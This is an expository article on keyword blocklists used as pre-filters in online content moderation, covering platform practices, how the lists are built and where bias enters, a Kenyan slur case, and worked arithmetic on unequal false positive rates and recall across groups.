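# Keyword blocklists as pre-filters in content moderation and their unequal effects on communities

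## What a keyword pre-filter is and where it sits in moderation

Content moderation is the work of deciding what people may post on an online platform and what happens to posts that break its rules. Large platforms divide this work between software and people. One of the oldest pieces of the software is the blocklist, a list of words, phrases or text patterns that triggers an action when a message contains one of them. (Blocklists of accounts or websites are a different tool with the same name.)

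Many platforms use a keyword blocklist as a pre-filter, a check that decides which messages reach the main moderation system. That system may be a human moderator, a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples to score or sort messages), or a guardrail model (a language model tuned to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy).

Keyword blocklists stop harmless messages that contain a listed word and let through abuse that doesn't. Each mistake is far more common in some communities than in others.

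### One message on its way to the chat

On Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, viewers type into a chat that scrolls beside the video. When a viewer tries to send a potentially harmful message, Twitch may first ask them to reconsider it. Twitch finished introducing these prompts during 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Twitch's hate speech moderation report* (2026).

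If the viewer goes ahead, Twitch runs the message through a site-wide word check. The company publishes little about this check. In August 2021, when bots were flooding streamers' chats with racist abuse, which users called hate raids, Twitch said it was "continually updating our sitewide banned word filters" (Tubefilter, 2021). *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence. The researchers sent messages into private test channels and recorded where each one ended up. Some reached neither the chat nor the queue for suspect messages, and when the researchers resent a few of these by hand, Twitch refused to post them. Most of the missing messages contained particular slurs, so the researchers, working from outside the system, inferred that a site-wide word check runs before everything else. This fits Twitch's 2021 statement.

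A message that passes is then checked against the individual channel's settings. The streamer can block messages containing any term on a list they keep, a feature that Petrocelli (2017) announced on Twitch's blog. The streamer can also switch on AutoMod, Twitch's machine-learning tool, and set its strictness from 0 to 4 in categories such as misogyny, disability and swearing. When AutoMod flags a message, Twitch holds it until one of the channel's moderators, who are mostly volunteers appointed by the streamer, allows or denies it. If the moderator allows the message, the other viewers see it. The remaining safeguards are deletion by a moderator, reports from users, and filters that viewers can set for their own screens.

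Twitch launched AutoMod to check messages before publication because people were reading abusive messages before a moderator could remove them, according to its *Moderators are the sword, now AutoMod is the shield* (2016). In the first half of 2022, AutoMod, blocked terms and similar channel settings withheld 75.7 million messages, while moderators removed 21.3 million by hand (Twitch, 2022). The larger figure combines word lists with the AutoMod classifier and doesn't show how many of the withheld messages were harmless.

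### Three roles for a list

A list can do three quite different jobs in such a sequence, and the job determines which of its mistakes anyone can still correct.

A *blocking filter* removes every match immediately and sends everything else on to further checks. Twitch's site-wide check appears to work this way. A blocking filter's wrong removals are final unless the sender appeals, because no later classifier or moderator receives the message. The whole system will therefore stop at least as many harmless messages as the list does, however good the later stages are.

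A *gating filter* does the reverse, sending only matches on to further checks and letting everything else through. Reddit's Automoderator, a program that applies rules written by each community's moderators, can work this way. *Reddit Automod Script* (rajtilakjee, 2023) includes a rule that applies the action "filter" to any submission containing the word "war" or "ban". This action holds the post for a moderator to approve or remove. A moderator can therefore approve a harmless post about a war film, but an abusive post that avoids the listed words gets no review unless another rule or a reader's complaint brings it to light. Gating saves time and money because only a small share of the traffic needs slow or expensive review.

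In the third role, a match is *one signal among several*. It adds to a score that also depends on the rest of the message, and perhaps on the sender's history, so in principle other evidence can outweigh it. In practice, the match may still decide the outcome. When Shukla and colleagues added slurs to a set of hateful messages that AutoMod had previously let through, AutoMod blocked all of them.

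A single platform can mix these roles. Discord, a chat service made up of community-run servers, also has a tool called AutoMod, though Discord's version consists largely of keyword filters. Discord advises moderators to block slurs outright and to use alerts for words that people often use innocently, so that a human can check the context. An alert-only rule is a loose form of gating, because the message still appears in the chat when moderators are notified.

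### What counts as a match

Each entry on a blocklist needs a rule for what counts as a match. The loosest common rule is substring matching, which flags any text where the entry's letters appear in sequence, even inside another word. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Such errors have since been called the Scunthorpe problem. Discord still lets moderators use substring matching by putting an asterisk on both sides of a keyword, and its guide gives the example of `*cat*`, which flags "scathing" and "locate".

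Whole-word matching catches a blocklist entry only when it stands alone, which Discord's developer documentation, *Auto Moderation*, defines as a word or phrase with white space around it. This lets "Scunthorpe" through but can still block harmless uses of a word with two meanings. In 2006 a man in Manchester discovered that his emails to the local council about a planning application had not got through, because they mentioned the "erection" of a structure. Whole-word matching is also easy to dodge. On Discord, the entry "test filter" does not match "testfilter".

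A filter can also match by word stem. On Twitch, a moderator can enter the start of a word followed by a wildcard, so `shoot*` matches both "shoots" and "shooting". It also matches "shootout", so it can catch messages about a penalty shootout.

The most flexible option is a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters, such as "any letter a, or the sign @ in its place". Discord recommends these to moderators who would otherwise have to think of 50 ways to spell "free Nitro" (Nitro is its paid subscription, which scammers often use as bait). It also warns that a badly written pattern can block acceptable messages from every user. Even a well-written pattern can be too broad for its purpose. The Reddit rule published by rajtilakjee includes the pattern `/?r/\w+`, which matches the name of any Reddit community. The rule would hold both an advertisement for a rival forum and a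 post advising a newcomer to try r/AskHistorians.

Small differences in matching rules also affect what gets blocked. Discord matches a phrase only when it appears exactly, while Twitch matches any message that contains all the words of a blocked term, in any order. A Twitch channel that blocks "go home" to stop a taunt against immigrants would also block "dad's home now, have to go".

The usual fix for a wrongly blocked word is an allowlist, a second list of exceptions. In 2008, the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because its filter matched words by sound, and "wh" in Māori usually sounds like an English "f". The town fixed this by adding its name to the allowlist. But an allowlist corrects only the errors someone has noticed, and someone with access to the settings has to add each exception.

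### Counting the mistakes

Suppose moderators read 10,000 messages, decide which break the rules, and compare their decisions with what a blocklist flags. The counts below are invented.

| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the list | 120 | 196 | 316 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,604 | 9,684 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged messages that break the rules (120 of 316, or 38%). *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking messages that the list flags (120 of 200, or 60%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that the list flags (196 of 9,800, or 2%).

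The 2% and the 38% describe the same list. They differ so much because harmless messages outnumber abusive ones by 49 to 1 in this example, so the 2% of harmless messages that the list stops outnumber the abusive messages it catches. A platform could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 2% while most of the messages it stopped were harmless. All three figures also depend on who judged the messages, because people disagree about what is abusive.

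### Who bears which mistake

A table of totals leaves out who wrote the messages and whom they were about, but separate tables for each group can show two kinds of inequality.

*Over-flagging* is a higher false positive rate for speech by or about one group than for speech by or about another. People who have done nothing wrong have their messages removed or held in a queue. One cause is that some blocklists include identity terms, words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a group and are not themselves insults. A filter that blocks "gay" flags a man who mentions his gay wedding as well as someone who uses the word to abuse him. Another cause is reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use in pride, friendship or solidarity. Twitch's guidelines permit some of these uses when the intent is clear, but word matching does not take intent into account.

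*Under-protection* is lower recall for abuse aimed at one group than for abuse aimed at another. It harms the targets, who go on reading the abuse. It arises when a list covers the slurs against one group well but those against another poorly, or when abusers turn to implicit hate, meaning hateful speech that contains no slur or swear word. Language also creates gaps. Discord's ready-made lists of slurs, sexual terms and severe profanity are only in English, so a server whose members suffer abuse in Tagalog gets little from them, and its moderators have to write their own.

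A blocking filter can fail to protect a group and silence its members at the same time, and the obvious remedy for one harm worsens the other. Adding a slur to the filter protects the people it is used to attack, but also silences those among them who have reclaimed it. Removing the slur lets them use it again, but also lets the attacks through. The platform's overall accuracy may hardly change in either case.

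### Why platforms still use lists

By 2026 language models can read a message in context, which no word list can do, but platforms still use word lists, mostly for practical reasons. The most obvious is speed. Live chat messages have to appear almost as soon as they are sent, and checking a short message against a few thousand entries takes negligible time. It also costs almost nothing, whereas a platform that put every message through a large model would pay for the computation each time, even though the great majority of messages are harmless.

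Lists are also predictable, mainly when moderators write them themselves. A moderator who blocks a word knows what will happen the next time somebody types it. Twitch also lets developers submit sample messages to check whether a channel's settings would block them. Discord keeps the contents of its ready-made lists secret to stop abusers from planning around them, so moderators who switch them on do not know exactly what they are blocking.

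During an attack, speed matters more than accuracy, and adding a word to a blocklist takes seconds, much less time than retraining a classifier. Discord's guide suggests adding the raiders' favourite words during the raid, and a moderator can add a word to a list by highlighting it in a message. Twitch's response to the 2021 hate raids included adding words to a blocklist for the whole site.

Finally, lists give communities control over their own standards. A Discord server can have three custom keyword filters of up to 1,000 entries each, remove words from the ready-made lists, and exempt particular members or channels, such as a channel for serious discussion where people need to be able to name a slur. Many communities have had few alternatives. Shukla and colleagues, looking for a platform to test, found that neither Discord nor Reddit had a built-in machine-learning model for offensive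 text. Word lists, backed by human moderators, have been the main automatic check on abuse there.

For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 other moderators. They found that moderators relied heavily on Automoderator and needed better tools to audit and tune its performance.

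## How blocklists are built and where bias enters

A filter can match only the words on its list, so many of its mistakes come from how those words were chosen. The people who chose them often did not have moderation in mind.

### Lists that began as something else

One much-reused free list comes from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which used it to filter autocomplete suggestions and recommendations, according to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). The company chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to *suggest* that people look at?" That question is sensible for autocomplete. The list contains "sex", and at worst a customer has to type the word in full. But if a platform uses the same list to block posts, it will delete a sex educator's posts that contain the word.

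The Shutterstock list spread beyond its original use. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how the makers of C4, a huge collection of web text for training language models, removed every page that contained a word on the list. IFTAS, which publishes guidance for small social networks, includes the list among several that a network could use to restrict posts or flag them for human review, but warns of unintended consequences.

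The Sentinel Project launched Hatebase, a crowd-sourced database of slurs, in 2013 as an early-warning system. Global Voices' *Say What?!* (2013) reported that Hatebase's makers wanted to help governments and aid groups use the prevalence of hate speech to predict regional violence. Internet users added terms and reported "sightings" of them, with locations. Harmless sightings matter little in forecasting, because analysts look at the trend. But content moderators also used Hatebase, and a filter that matches its terms can catch people's harmless messages.

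Overblocking does even less harm in *wordfilter*, a free module for programs that generate text, because a program whose sentence is blocked can produce another.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its slur lists specifically for moderation. Much of what outsiders know about these lists comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts and can overturn them.

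### Choosing the first words

The easiest way to start a list is to copy one. *profane-words*, a free English list, merges several others, and its author admits, "I don't even know what at least half of these words mean." Copying also makes lists look better supported than they are. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) combined the 403 English words of the Shutterstock list with a 958-word list described as containing everything Google bans. The result had 965 different words, so 396 of Shutterstock's 403 were already in the longer list. Two people working independently would be unlikely to agree that closely, so an entry that appears in both lists probably reflects one person's decision.

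Some blocklists include identity terms. Many researchers have started from a list of more than 1,300 words hosted at Carnegie Mellon University, although its curators warn that many people would not find some of the words offensive. For *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) had to edit the list so that it would not remove mentions of people by identity, such as "asian" and "canadian". For *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022), a study of transcription errors in children's videos on YouTube, researchers combined the same list with a shorter one and removed words such as "Italian", "American" and "Muslim" by hand.

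Customers of commercial products can inherit blocklist entries without knowing it. Jared, a customer of the chat software company Sendbird, reported in *Questionable defaults for profanity filter* that its default profanity list included "gay", "lesbian", "islam", "jewish", "god" and "canada". Sendbird replied that it would consider the suggestion. It said customers could meanwhile download the list, delete words and upload their own version, though this only helps customers who read the list.

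An identity term can get onto a list by passing a reasonable-looking test. Hatebase's *What qualifies as hate speech?* gave undecided contributors four questions: whether the term refers to a specific group, whether it *can* be used with malicious intent, whether third-party sources online document it, and whether finding it in a random tweet would be potentially meaningful. "Gay" passes all four. Hatebase's formal definition was narrower, covering only terms that categorize a group by "malignant, qualitative and/or subjective attributes", but the second question requires only that malicious use be possible, and abusers can use any group's name maliciously.

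Requiring citations can leave real slurs off a blocklist. Dictionaries and news stories document slurs against large, much-studied minorities, but a slur used only in one valley, in a language with little written online, may have no citation. Under the policy in Hatebase's *What does it mean when a piece of vocabulary is "disabled"*, editors usually disabled a term if it was not considered hate speech and nobody could supply compelling citations, and contributors could not add it again.

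Recording what people actually say is slower but avoids some of this. The children's-video researchers also used 76 taboo words that an earlier field study had recorded from children aged 1 to 10. But this method finds only words that the observed people use. The children's words did not include "rape", so the researchers still needed the longer list.

### Letting past removals choose

A platform with years of moderation records can have a program pick the words. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, did this with comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports site, to get a simple baseline for their neural networks. From 1.45 million moderated comments they took every word that occurred in more than 100 of them, 21,940 words in all, and scored each one:

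*score of a word = rejected comments containing it ÷ all comments containing it*

A new comment gets the highest score of any word in it. The site then sets a cut-off above which the system rejects comments.

Suppose that "Albanian" occurs in 400 old comments and that moderators rejected 240 of them for abusing Albanians. The word would score 0.6, while an ordinary word like "stadium" would score around 0.34, because moderators rejected 34% of all the comments. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would reject a comment that merely reports the signing of an Albanian striker, however many harmless words the comment contained. "Albanian" scores high because abusers often write about Albanians, even though nobody decided that the word itself was offensive.

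The frequency threshold can instead exclude slurs against small minorities. A slur that appeared in only 60 comments would never enter the list, even if moderators rejected every one. Pavlopoulos and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10 comments for their smaller training sets, which admits rarer words but scores them on less evidence.

A learned list also reproduces the moderators' habits. Gazzetta sometimes told its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events. When five annotators re-judged 1,500 of the comments under normal standards, rejections fell from 432 to 326. Words that were in the news during the strict periods will therefore tend to score too high, and the list will keep applying the stricter standard after those periods end.

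A builder can also train a simple classifier and keep the words that raise its score most. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, trained a model that gives each word or short phrase a weight. The model misclassified a tweet by a gay man who was delighted to see an openly queer actor in a leading role, an error they attributed to the words "gay" and "queer". A blocklist built from that model's weights would risk including both words, and it would have even less context than the model to correct such errors.

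### Adding variants

People misspell slurs to get past filters, so list-makers add the misspellings they have seen. IFTAS's *Reserved Words List*, a deliberately short list for screening usernames, has five entries for the N-word, three of them with digits in place of letters, but only one each for a slur against Roma and a slur against Arabs. Changing a letter is therefore enough to get the slur against Roma past the list, but someone using the N-word has to find a spelling other than those five.

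Adding variants can also erase distinctions that speakers make. Davidson and colleagues point out that some African Americans use the form of the N-word ending in *-a* in everyday conversation, whereas raters generally associate the form ending in *-er* with hate speech. The Shutterstock list includes the *-a* form. A wildcard after the first few letters would catch both forms, so a rule against a slur would also block part of a dialect. To avoid a similar problem in their own work, Davidson and colleagues checked that their program for stripping word endings had not merged different forms of a homophobic slur.

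Some variants are emojis. In February 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis to target Black people. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Board recommended that Meta audit and periodically update the data it uses to train its enforcement systems. It also wanted Meta to watch for such emojis around big sporting events, including the 2026 World Cup. A blocklist can include emojis, but most people use the monkey emoji to refer to monkeys or to joke, so blocking it would mostly catch harmless posts.

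### Covering languages and regions

The Shutterstock project has lists for 28 languages, including Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, but not Swahili, Bengali or Urdu. Volunteers wrote lists for the languages they knew. Hatebase aimed much wider, and by 2018 it had 1,100 terms in 90 languages, or about 12 per language on average, according to The Sentinel Project's *hate in every language we need your help* (2018), an appeal for native speakers. A platform can truthfully claim to cover 90 languages while having almost no terms for many of them.

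Translated or borrowed lists introduce their own errors, and even a native speaker's list can be too broad. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch language model whose developer excluded every training document containing a term from a list based on Wikipedia's page about Dutch profanity. Dutch swearing often uses the names of diseases, so the list includes "pleuritis", which is also the medical term for inflammation of the lining of the lungs. It also includes "pestkop" (bully), so the filter would remove a school's advice on dealing with bullies. The developer acknowledged that the list was strict and that words such as "zak" (an insult, but also a bag) have harmless meanings, and planned to refine it. Losing some good documents may be tolerable when selecting training data from a large supply, but in moderation each wrongly blocked post affects the person who wrote it.

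To account for regional differences in meaning, Meta keeps a separate slur list for each "market", which it defines as a combination of countries and languages or dialects. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) explains that people in different countries can share a language without sharing its slurs. However, if a post in one language contains a word from another market's list, Meta's software highlights it for reviewers everywhere as a possible violation. This helps immigrants who are abused in their first language, but it could also flag an innocent word spelled like a foreign slur. Meta told the Oversight Board that it bans slurs globally but designates them market by market. The Board found this confusing because users could not tell whether a word on one market's list was forbidden everywhere.

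### Testing a word before it goes live

Shutterstock relied on what it called its best guess. Meta requires its regional teams to collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing a proposed slur, along with news articles and other background. If a word has a common innocent sense, a sample of 50 posts will usually include it, but will give only a rough estimate of how often the word is used that way. If 25 of the 50 are abusive, the true share of abusive uses could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, assuming the sample is random. A sample of posts that users had reported would overstate that share.

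Davidson and colleagues tested Hatebase's vocabulary by paying people to judge almost 25,000 tweets that contained its terms. The raters judged only a small share to be hate speech, and entries such as "charlie" and "bird" were mostly harmless. The researchers then published a shorter version of the list, arguing that anyone who must use a list should prefer a small one with high precision to a large one with high recall.

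Pruning a blocklist for precision helps people whose posts a filter would wrongly stop, but it gives the least protection to groups whose slurs are also everyday words. One of the tweets in the study called for the deportation of "every slant" in Los Angeles, using a slur for East Asians. A high-precision list has to leave out "slant" because most people who write it mean a slope, but it can keep slurs that have no other meaning.

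The opinions of the people who judged the tweets also matter. They tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but words that demean women as merely offensive. A blocklist limited to the words they called hateful would omit many that men use to abuse women. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shortened Hatebase list does include misogynist terms but has no vocabulary relating to trans people. Used as a filter, the list would therefore rarely block harmless posts about trans people, but it would also miss slurs against them.

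### Who approves an entry, and who can take it off

| List | How a word gets on | How a word comes off |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Anyone can propose it; the project's maintainers accept or ignore the proposal | The same way |
| Hatebase | Any user could add it, subject to editors | Editors could disable it until the service closed in 2022 |
| Learned from removals | It occurs often enough and scores high enough | Someone recomputes the list from newer decisions |
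| Meta | A regional team proposes it and a policy team reviews it | An audit, or a request from a regional or policy team |

Open editing at least leaves a record. Hatebase froze an entry when two users kept reversing each other's definitions, or when the edits turned political, until its staff could find a neutral definition. Meta keeps its lists confidential, so members of a targeted group can't point out that a word is missing or that a listed word is harmless. In *South Africa Slurs* (2022), the Oversight Board asked Meta to explain the secrecy, even though it agreed with the removal in that case, which involved an apartheid-era slur for Black people. The Board later asked Meta to publish how it creates and enforces the lists, and its 2022 account of the process followed from recommendations of this kind.

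Secrecy can also hide why a word is on a blocklist. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, stored its list of 1,170 banned words in scrambled form. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at New York University, examined the words. According to NYU's *Banned*, some seemed meant more to save the company embarrassment than to shield users from offensive text.

Even after Meta designates a word as a slur, its guidance allows people to use the word about themselves, condemn it, report on it, or mean something else by it. But reviewers must treat a post as a violation when the context is unclear, and reclaimed slurs often come with little context. *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta removed and restored only after the Oversight Board asked about them. In one, a gay man filmed himself walking through Berlin and called himself "ibne", a Turkish slur for gay men. Another told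 the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose last name is a caste name that people also use as a slur against Dalits.

### What happens to a list afterwards

Adding a word to a blocklist is easier than removing it. Someone who has just seen an attack has a reason to add the attackers' vocabulary, but nobody has the same reason to check a year later whether the words still belong there. Outsiders cannot tell which of the words Twitch added during the 2021 hate raids are still on its list. Sendbird's default list contained both "feel the bern", a slogan from Bernie Sanders's US presidential campaigns, and "feel the burn", presumably because somebody wanted to keep an election out of a chat room. The second entry would keep blocking people who were talking about exercise after the election was over.

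The free lists have mostly stopped changing, so none is likely to contain a slur that appeared last year, but copies of them remain in use. The Shutterstock list's maintainers have merged 18 of 99 proposed changes, none of them in the year before the count, according to Ecosyste.ms' *LDNOOBW / List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words issue stats*. A successor, *LDNOOBW V2*, pools many old lists into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages and still asks native speakers to review the words it has already copied. Hatebase survives as an archive, and Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues' *hate speech and offensive language* (2017), which hosts the shortened version online, carries a notice that active maintenance has ended.

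Meta reviews its lists, but perhaps less regularly than it used to. In 2022 it described an annual audit. By 2025 it had told the Board that the frequency depended on how it allocated resources, including regional expertise. Meta also changed what happens after a match. In January 2025 it announced that it would treat hateful conduct as a less severe violation and rely more on user reports and less on automatic detection. It kept removing such content automatically in countries in crisis and in Kenya, where campaigning for the 2027 election had already begun.

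### One word, argued both ways

"Tugeges" is the plural of a Kikuyu word for someone so confused that they gape vacantly at the world. The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group. Around the 2022 general election, Kenyans widely used the word for Kikuyu who they believed had voted without thinking. In January 2024, Meta added it to the slur list for its Swahili markets, with the translation "retarded Kikuyu".

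A year later, a Facebook user posted a comment dismissing a statement by Rigathi Gachagua, a Kikuyu politician and former deputy president, as meant for "tugeges". Meta's software removed the comment and gave the user a strike, and a human moderator upheld the removal on appeal. Meta took the word off its list in mid-2025, after the Oversight Board began asking about it, and restored the comment that July, five months after it first appeared. The Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) then formally overturned the removal.

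The case for listing "tugeges" rests on the risk of ethnic violence in Kenya. Ethnic hate speech helped fuel the violence that killed about 1,200 people after the 2007 election. Some speakers do use the word to attack Kikuyus for their ethnicity. In June 2024 the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, the state body that works against ethnic hatred, warned the public that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people". A platform that acts only after violence begins is too late, and the Board itself accepted that Meta was right to start looking for hate speech well before the 2027 vote.

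Blocking a word can do less harm than allowing it even if most of its uses are not abusive. Let *p* be the share of uses that are abusive, *H* the harm of leaving one abusive post up, and *C* the harm of removing one harmless post. Removing every use does less harm than leaving every use up when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*H* + *C*). If an abusive post does nine times as much harm as a wrongful removal, listing the word is worthwhile once more than 10% of its uses are abusive. Hardly anyone would dispute that *p* is high enough for the apartheid-era slur in the South African case.

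Every term in the formula is disputed for "tugeges". Experts told the Board that the word's meaning had broadened since 2022 and that many people now used it for anyone who follows a politician blindly, whatever their ethnicity. Other Kenyan languages have equivalent words. The cohesion commission criticized the word but left it out of its own lexicon of hate speech. The Legal Journal on Technology's *TLJTs Response to Meta Oversight Board* (2025) called Meta's translation an extreme misinterpretation. All this lowers *p*. *C* is higher than it looks because the harmless posts are largely political arguments during a campaign, when people normally mock a rival's supporters. The formula also leaves out the options between deleting a post and ignoring it.

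The Board concluded that the word could have qualified as a slur in 2022, but arguably no longer did when Meta listed it and certainly did not by the time of the comment. That seems right for automatic removal, since Meta based its case on how people had talked during an election more than a year earlier. The Board recommended that Meta warn people when they are about to post something that may break the rules. Meta replied in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025, updated February 2026) that it already had comparable tools. Its main example was a short course that lets users erase a first strike. The course helps users only after a removal, and it does not keep unsuitable words off the list.

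Using the list as a gating filter would have been less harsh, but this comment might still have been removed. A moderator read it on appeal and upheld the removal because Meta's list defined the word as a slur. A reviewer can correct a bad entry only if the accompanying guidance includes the word's other meaning.

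## The arithmetic of unequal flagging

A blocklist can harm one group far more than another, even if every entry is defensible and the software treats every sender alike. The two worked examples below, one about speakers and one about targets of abuse, use invented numbers.

### One word, two groups of speakers

Suppose that groups A and B each send 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 break the rules, and that the platform's blocklist contains one word. Group A uses the word in 4,000 messages, 95% of them harmless, perhaps because it is a slur the group has reclaimed. Group B uses it in 500 messages, 40% of them harmless.

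| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged messages | 4,000 | 500 |
| Flagged but harmless | 3,800 | 200 |
| Flagged and rule-breaking | 200 | 300 |
| False positive rate (out of 99,000 harmless messages) | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 5% | 60% |
| Recall (out of 1,000 rule-breaking messages) | 20% | 30% |

A harmless message from group A is 19 times as likely to trigger the list as one from group B, although the two groups break the rules equally often. Someone in group A who sends 1,000 harmless messages can expect to lose about 38 of them, and someone in group B about two. The list also catches less of the rule-breaking in group A than in group B, so group A doesn't get a cleaner conversation.

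A group's false positive rate depends on its vocabulary, so behaving well does not lower it. To match group B's rate, members of group A would have to stop using the word in 3,600 of the 3,800 harmless messages where they now use it.

A platform that pooled the two groups would count 4,500 flags, 500 of them correct, and report a precision of 11% and a false positive rate of 2%, neither of which is accurate for either group.

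Somebody defending the list might propose another test of fairness, namely whether a flag is equally trustworthy whoever sent the message. This means equal precision, and the list in the example fails that test too. But a list can pass it and still be unequal. For every rule-breaking message it catches, a list flags (1 − precision)/precision harmless ones. If *v* is the share of a group's messages that break the rules, then:

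*false positive rate = v/(1 − v) × recall × (1 − precision)/precision*

Suppose a blocklist has 60% precision and 30% recall for each of two groups. If 1% of the first group's messages break the rules, the false positive rate for that group, meaning the share of its harmless messages that the list flags, is 0.2%. If 5% of the second group's messages break the rules, the rate for that group is 1.05%. People who follow the rules lose about five times as large a share of their messages in the second group as in the first, because other members of their group break the rules more often. If a list makes any wrong flags, equal precision and recall give equal false positive rates only when the groups break the rules equally often.

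### Adding a second check

Few platforms rely on a list alone, so what matters is the combined error of the list and the second check that follows it. Let *f* be the list's false positive rate and *r* its recall. Let *h* and *c* be the second check's false positive rate and recall, measured only on the messages that reach it.

| | Blocking filter | Gating filter |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of the whole system | *f* + (1 − *f*)*h* | *f* × *h* |
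| Recall of the whole system | *r* + (1 − *r*)*c* | *r* × *c* |

A classifier that runs after a blocking filter can only add to the wrong removals. Suppose it wrongly removes 0.5% of the harmless messages that get past the list. The final false positive rates are then 4.3% for group A and 0.7% for group B. If the classifier never removed a harmless message, the rates would fall to 3.8% and 0.2%, but the ratio between them would grow from about 6 to 1 to 19 to 1, because all the remaining errors would come from the list. A platform that improves its classifier every year but never revisits its blocking filter will end up in roughly this position.

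Group A loses far fewer harmless messages with a gating filter than with automatic deletion. If a moderator reads every flagged message and wrongly removes a tenth of the harmless ones, group A loses 0.38% of its harmless messages and group B loses 0.02%. Each loss is a tenth of what it was, but the ratio is still 19 to 1. Review also delays 3,800 of group A's harmless messages, against 200 of group B's, and delaying a joke by two minutes in a live chat can be as bad as deleting it.

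X has described using keywords partly in this way. In an older report for EU readers, it listed keywords and text patterns among the rules of thumb that let it react quickly to new kinds of violation, and said these flag posts for human review. X also runs machine-learning models that flag posts, so a post without the keywords can still reach a reviewer.

### Abuse that the list does not contain

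The second example concerns the people targeted by abuse. Suppose abusers send 1,000 hateful messages about group C and 1,000 about group D. A listed slur appears in 40% of the messages about C but 6% of those about D. Suppose also that the platform's classifier catches 20% of hateful messages, whether or not they contain a slur.

Without the list, recall is 20% for both groups. Used as a blocking filter, the list removes 400 of the messages about group C, and the classifier finds 20% of the remaining 600, or 120, for a total of 520. For group D, the list removes 60 and the classifier finds 188 of the remaining 940, for a total of 248.

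| Arrangement | Recall, group C | Recall, group D |
|---|---:|---:|
| No list, classifier with 20% recall | 20% | 20% |
| Blocking filter, then the same classifier | 52% | 24.8% |
| Blocking filter, then a classifier with 90% recall | 94% | 90.6% |
| Gating filter, then a reviewer who catches 90% | 36% | 5.4% |

Adding the blocking filter leaves neither group more exposed to abuse than before, but it creates a 27-point gap in recall where there was none. One can reasonably defend this, since refusing to protect C until the platform can protect D equally well would leave more hatred on the site and help nobody. However, average recall has nearly doubled, from 20% to 38.4%, and a company watching that average may decide the problem is under control and postpone work on the classifier. Improving the classifier would do the most to protect group D, whose abusers seldom use listed words. A classifier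 with 90% recall would shrink the gap to 3.4 points.

Gating has the opposite effect. Final recall can never exceed the list's recall, so even a faultless reviewer would stop only 6% of the abuse aimed at D. Hiring better reviewers widens the gap between C and D in percentage points, but C still gets 6.7 times as much protection because the reviewer's skill multiplies both figures equally. Adding slurs to the list would help D only to the extent that abusers use them.

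Gating is still useful despite this, because reviewers can't read everything. In the first example, moderators who read the 4,500 flagged messages would find 500 that break the rules, while 4,500 messages picked at random would contain about 45. Reviewers could spend most of their time on the flagged messages and a little on a random sample of the rest. They would find few violations in the sample, but they would learn which groups' abuse the list was missing.

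The size of the benefit from a blocking filter depends heavily on the assumption that the classifier is no better at catching slurs than other hateful messages. If the classifier already caught every message with a listed slur and 20% of the others, it would reach 52% and 24.8% without any list, and the list would add nothing. Twitch's AutoMod behaved somewhat like this when Shukla and colleagues added slurs to messages it had let through, and their audit still found gaps between groups. To predict what a list will add, a platform has to know how many of the matching messages its classifier would miss.

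### How a weak filter scores 95%

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are right, counting both the violations removed and the harmless messages left alone. In the first example, the list is 95.4% accurate for group A and 99.1% for group B. A platform that removed nothing would be 99% accurate for both, since 99% of each group's messages are harmless.

Each correct flag raises a blocklist's accuracy relative to removing nothing, and each wrong flag lowers it by the same amount. The list is therefore more accurate than removing nothing whenever its precision is above 50%, however little of the abuse it finds.

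Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) demonstrated the problem on real comments in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They used Civil Comments, an archive from a commenting tool for independent news sites. At least ten people had judged each comment, and it counted as toxic if half of them called it toxic. They trained a simple model to predict toxicity, took the ten words that raised its score most, and simulated a filter that removed every comment containing any of those words.

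About 100,000 of the 1.7 million comments were toxic, or 5.9%. The filter removed 57,000 comments, with a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%, so it removed about 24,000 harmless comments and left about 67,000 toxic ones in place. Its accuracy was nearly 95%. Removing nothing would have been 94.1% accurate, so the filter raised accuracy by about half a percentage point.

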